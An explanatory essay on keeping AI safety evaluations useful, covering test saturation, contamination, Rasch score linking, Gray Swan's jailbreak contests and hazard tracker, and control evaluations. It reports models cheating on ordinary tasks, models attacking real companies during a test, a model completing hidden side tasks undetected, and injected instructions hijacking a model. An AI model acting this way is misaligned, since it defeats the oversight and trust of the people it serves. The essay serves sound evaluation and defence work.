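The DNA test is the easiest to retire because its automatic grader could reject valid designs and accept useless ones. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, so Anthropic isn't hiding an alarming score by retiring the test.

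The influence test is more troubling. In July, Anthropic reported that a low-refusal version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. Thirty-nine days later, a low-refusal Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. It is fair to doubt this result because the targets were simulated, and real people may be harder to persuade. Saturation is a poor reason to doubt it, because a test that can't separate two very capable models may still show correctly that both are above the threshold.

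Without the AI research tasks, Anthropic relies on how the model performs in its staff's daily work and on measures of how fast its research is moving. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company is "going on vibes" and sees no sign that it will fix this. Experienced researchers probably notice weaknesses that a benchmark would miss. But they work for the company whose release depends on their opinion, and outsiders can't repeat their assessment to check it.

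### Keeping items out of training data

The simplest protection is a held-out set, although only its owner can then run the test. Held-out items can still leak, because an outside tester who uses a company's ordinary service sends every question to that company's computers. The tester needs an agreement that the company won't store the questions or train on them. Even if no model trains on the items, a developer that runs the same private set on 50 checkpoints and picks the best can get a score that is partly luck.

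Each file of a published test can include a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has probably trained on some of the test's files.

Marker strings are easy to add, but they only work if developers filter for them and people who copy the items keep the marker. A student who translates ten questions for a blog will probably leave it out. Markers couldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified very well, because the original faults and repairs were on public websites before anyone built the test. OpenAI also recommends password protection, which stops automated programs from collecting the files but doesn't stop people from reposting them.

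### New versions, variants and harder tasks

Test owners can replace items on a regular schedule. WMDP paid at least $48 a question. At that minimum, 500 new questions every quarter would cost $96,000 a year, not counting expert checks. A yearly schedule would be cheaper but too slow for a test like LAB-Bench, which models nearly mastered in two months. Because good items take months to write, it is better to begin the next version when the best model reaches perhaps 60% than to wait for a fixed date.

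A program can generate variants much more cheaply. The developer in the running example could use one to change the names, passwords and layout of the replica network before each run. A model that had memorised the old route would then fail. But if every version has the same underlying weakness, a model that has learned to look for it will pass them all. Random changes can also make some versions accidentally easy, so somebody has to check a sample.

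Harder tasks stay useful for longer, but they are expensive to calibrate. A tester who times three people on each of 20 tasks, at about 40 hours per task, must pay for about 2,400 hours of skilled work. Results on larger tasks are also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for many more reasons when testers move from a single model to systems of several agents.

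Testers can reduce the cost of comparing models with people in two ways. The first is to enter the model in existing human contests. Anthropic has entered Claude in public hacking competitions, which often last several days and attract entrants ranging from high-school teams to professional security researchers. But testers can't rerun a competition under the same conditions, and contestants may publish their solutions afterwards. The second is to reuse existing human results. For an RNA design task, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. The data are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

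Sometimes an old test only needs a new measure. In the RNA task, Anthropic used to report each model's best design, but it found that the median design separated recent models more clearly. Slater suggests measuring how much effort or money an attack takes. Two models might both reach the file server every time, one for $400 and the other for $15, and the difference would matter to a criminal planning to attack 1,000 firms. Testers should keep old transcripts so they can apply a new measure to earlier models. They should also report both measures for a while, because readers may otherwise suspect them of choosing the one that gives the result they want.

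### Misuse reports, contests and incidents

Test authors can also base new items on real cases of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic published its third report on misuse since March 2025. According to Mint, it covers seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from scams to weapons research. In one case, somebody asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would be done at a military research institute. Few test authors would have thought of such an ordinary request.

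Test authors can turn reports into items with very little work, but reports have two weaknesses as a source. First, they arrive late. An item from this report could describe an attempt nine months old. Apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Anthropic's newest class of models, so the attackers may not have known what those models could do for them. Second, the report prints some of the prompts, so future models may train on them. Test authors should therefore keep the attacker's aim but write a new request.

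Public attack contests supply fresh attacks faster. In an early one, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, people attacked models from eight companies in 2,200 sessions of 50 minutes each. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) reports that the challenges included making a model do bad maths or claim to be human, so the results had little to do with weapons. The organisers planned to publish their findings the following February.

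Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024, or about one every six weeks, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times. Prizes average somewhat more than $50,000 per contest, which is cheap compared with paying experts to write each prompt. But only 1,179 participants succeeded, an average of about 133 times each, so test authors would probably have to remove many near-duplicates. Participants also attack whatever earns prizes, so a contest won't reveal threats that its organisers left out.

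Incidents are the rarest source of new tests and often the most useful for studying propensity. After Anthropic's models attacked real companies during a test, a developer could build a scenario in which the model finds increasingly clear signs that its target is real, and measure when it stops. The developer would need a convincing environment with no actual route to the internet. A later model may have been trained on accounts of the incident and recognise the scenario, so the details should differ from those of the incident.

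### How scores stay comparable

When testers replace an old set with a harder one, every model's score drops, and nobody can tell whether a new model that scores 60% on the new set is better than an old model that scored 90% on the old set. Testers run some models on both sets to connect the scores.

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for human examinations, gives the simplest way to do this. The chance P that a model answers an item correctly is

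P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. To find the difference from a score, testers rearrange the formula:

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a model scores 95% on the old set and 50% on the new one. Its ability is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 units, above the old set's difficulty and equal to the new set's, so the new set is 2.94 units harder. The formula then predicts how other models will do.

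| Model | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | 80% | 17% |
| The model that took both tests | 95% | 50% |
| A model one unit more able | 98% | 73% |

The extra unit of ability adds only 3 points on the old set but 23 on the new one. With 100 questions in each set, a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance, while a 23-point gain would be strong evidence of a real improvement.

The developer must also convert its threshold when it moves to the harder set. A model that scores 50% on the old set would score only 5% on the new one, so keeping the threshold at 50% would raise the ability needed to reach it by 2.94 units, perhaps without anybody noticing.

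Scores from a single model give only an imprecise conversion between two tests. If the old set has 100 questions, a score of 95% is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%, so the difference between the model's ability and the questions' difficulty could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.1 units. Testers should run several models of different abilities on both sets. If the weaker model scores 35% on the new set instead of the expected 17%, the two sets probably measure somewhat different skills, and no single conversion will work.

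The Rasch model also assumes that an AI model can't get items right by guessing and that every item is sound. Guessing puts a floor under scores on multiple-choice questions, and faulty items can lower the ceiling, as in SWE-bench Verified. More complicated formulas can allow for both, but they need more data.

Anthropic provides a small real example. It ran two models on both versions of the virology test.

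| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On the Rasch scale, the updated version is 0.16 units harder for Opus 5 and 0.12 units easier for Mythos 5, so on average the two versions are almost equally difficult. This supports Anthropic's view that the update didn't change the test much. But the two models ranked in the opposite order on the updated version, so a gap of three or four points on this test is very weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

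Anthropic also uses an index, adapted from one by Epoch AI, that combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so it can keep comparing models after one benchmark is retired. The estimate for Mythos 5.1 was 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. However, the index measures general ability, so it could miss a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill.

### Gray Swan's hazard tracker

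Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It mostly measures safeguards and behaviour, not the upper limit of what a model can do. Four of its nine risk areas are catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company keeps its test items private, uses attacks from its contests, publishes a record of changes and invites people to report errors.

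The table shows results for three models from November. The middle columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

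Cheating rates distinguish models best. iAfrica reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test is therefore far from saturated across the industry, but it may soon stop distinguishing between the models that cheat least, whose rates are already close to zero.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but its wider business gives readers some reason for caution. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company has raised $40 million from investors and sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, among others. It also sells a filter trained on data from its contests, so it benefits when people worry about attacks. Kolter, a co-founder, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

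Gray Swan is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks that it developed with NVIDIA, which makes AI models as well as chips. The partnership doesn't seem to have led Gray Swan to favour NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model had the worst result on hidden malicious instructions. These took control of the model within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time. The results for OpenAI are harder to interpret because its model had the best result on cheating and readers can't inspect the 25 scenarios. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, but an independent group with access to the scenarios could check.

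### Public and private tests

The two SWE-bench audits are the best argument for public tests. OpenAI didn't write the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but it could read them and the checks that scored them, so it could show that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If the tasks and checks had been private, other companies might still be quoting the scores. Public tests also let a critic repeat a surprising result.

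Their weakness is contamination, which OpenAI still found in SWE-bench Pro, although less of it than in the older set.

Private tests last longer, but only their owners can audit them, and an audit is expensive and may embarrass the owner. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a compromise: each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. If a company's models do much better than a rival's on the company's own tests but no better on the rival's tests, the company has probably fitted its models to its own tests.

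Private test items are still the better choice for dangerous capabilities, provided that independent experts can review them in confidence. If the items are safe to publish, the owner can release them when it retires the test. An audit at that point can still show whether past decisions depended on faulty items.

### When no test can rule a capability out

Until about 2025, developers mostly argued that their models were safe because they couldn't do anything very dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in January 2025 that companies were implicitly relying on low scores. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. They failed within months for help with known biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could provide such help.

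More testing of the same kind wouldn't restore the argument. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, where experts averaged 0.221, and passed Anthropic's warning level on both long virology tasks. Anthropic still doesn't claim that the model has definitely crossed its lower threshold for weapons, but treats the model as though it had. In its misuse report, Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, as quoted by Mint.

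Anthropic still argues that its models fall short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but that argument now depends largely on expert judgement. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. Experts who tried to develop an attack with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. None has yet given any model a 4, which means help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Human ratings like these won't saturate as quickly as a list of questions, but they vary a lot. Two of the chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. With so few raters, the choice of experts could change the result.

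Once a developer assumes that a model has the dangerous ability, it needs to know whether its safeguards will work. Anthropic writes that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the protections for that threshold are already in place. This is reasonable, since more measurement wouldn't change what the company does. But the developer should still estimate how far past the threshold the model is, because that determines how much damage one failure of the safeguards could do.

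Redwood Research developed control evaluations for models that might act on their own. These tests assume that the model is working against its developer. People devise strategies the model might use to defeat the protections, and testers check whether the model could carry them out. In its own control evaluations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

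Tests of safeguards go out of date mainly because attackers improve, so they need new attacks more than harder questions. They also need to account for repeated attempts. With a failure rate of 2.9% per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse would fail at least once in 25 independent attempts about 52% of the time. Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

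In early 2025, Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, which were rudimentary and had no common standards. According to Axios, Anthropic has since said it is creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure what an attacker can do after bypassing a model's safeguards, as well as whether a bypass is possible. A bypass that produces only textbook chemistry would then count for much less than one that gets an amateur past a bottleneck. Telling the two apart requires the same threat models and expert graders as a capability test, so developers will still need them after their models have passed the old tests.
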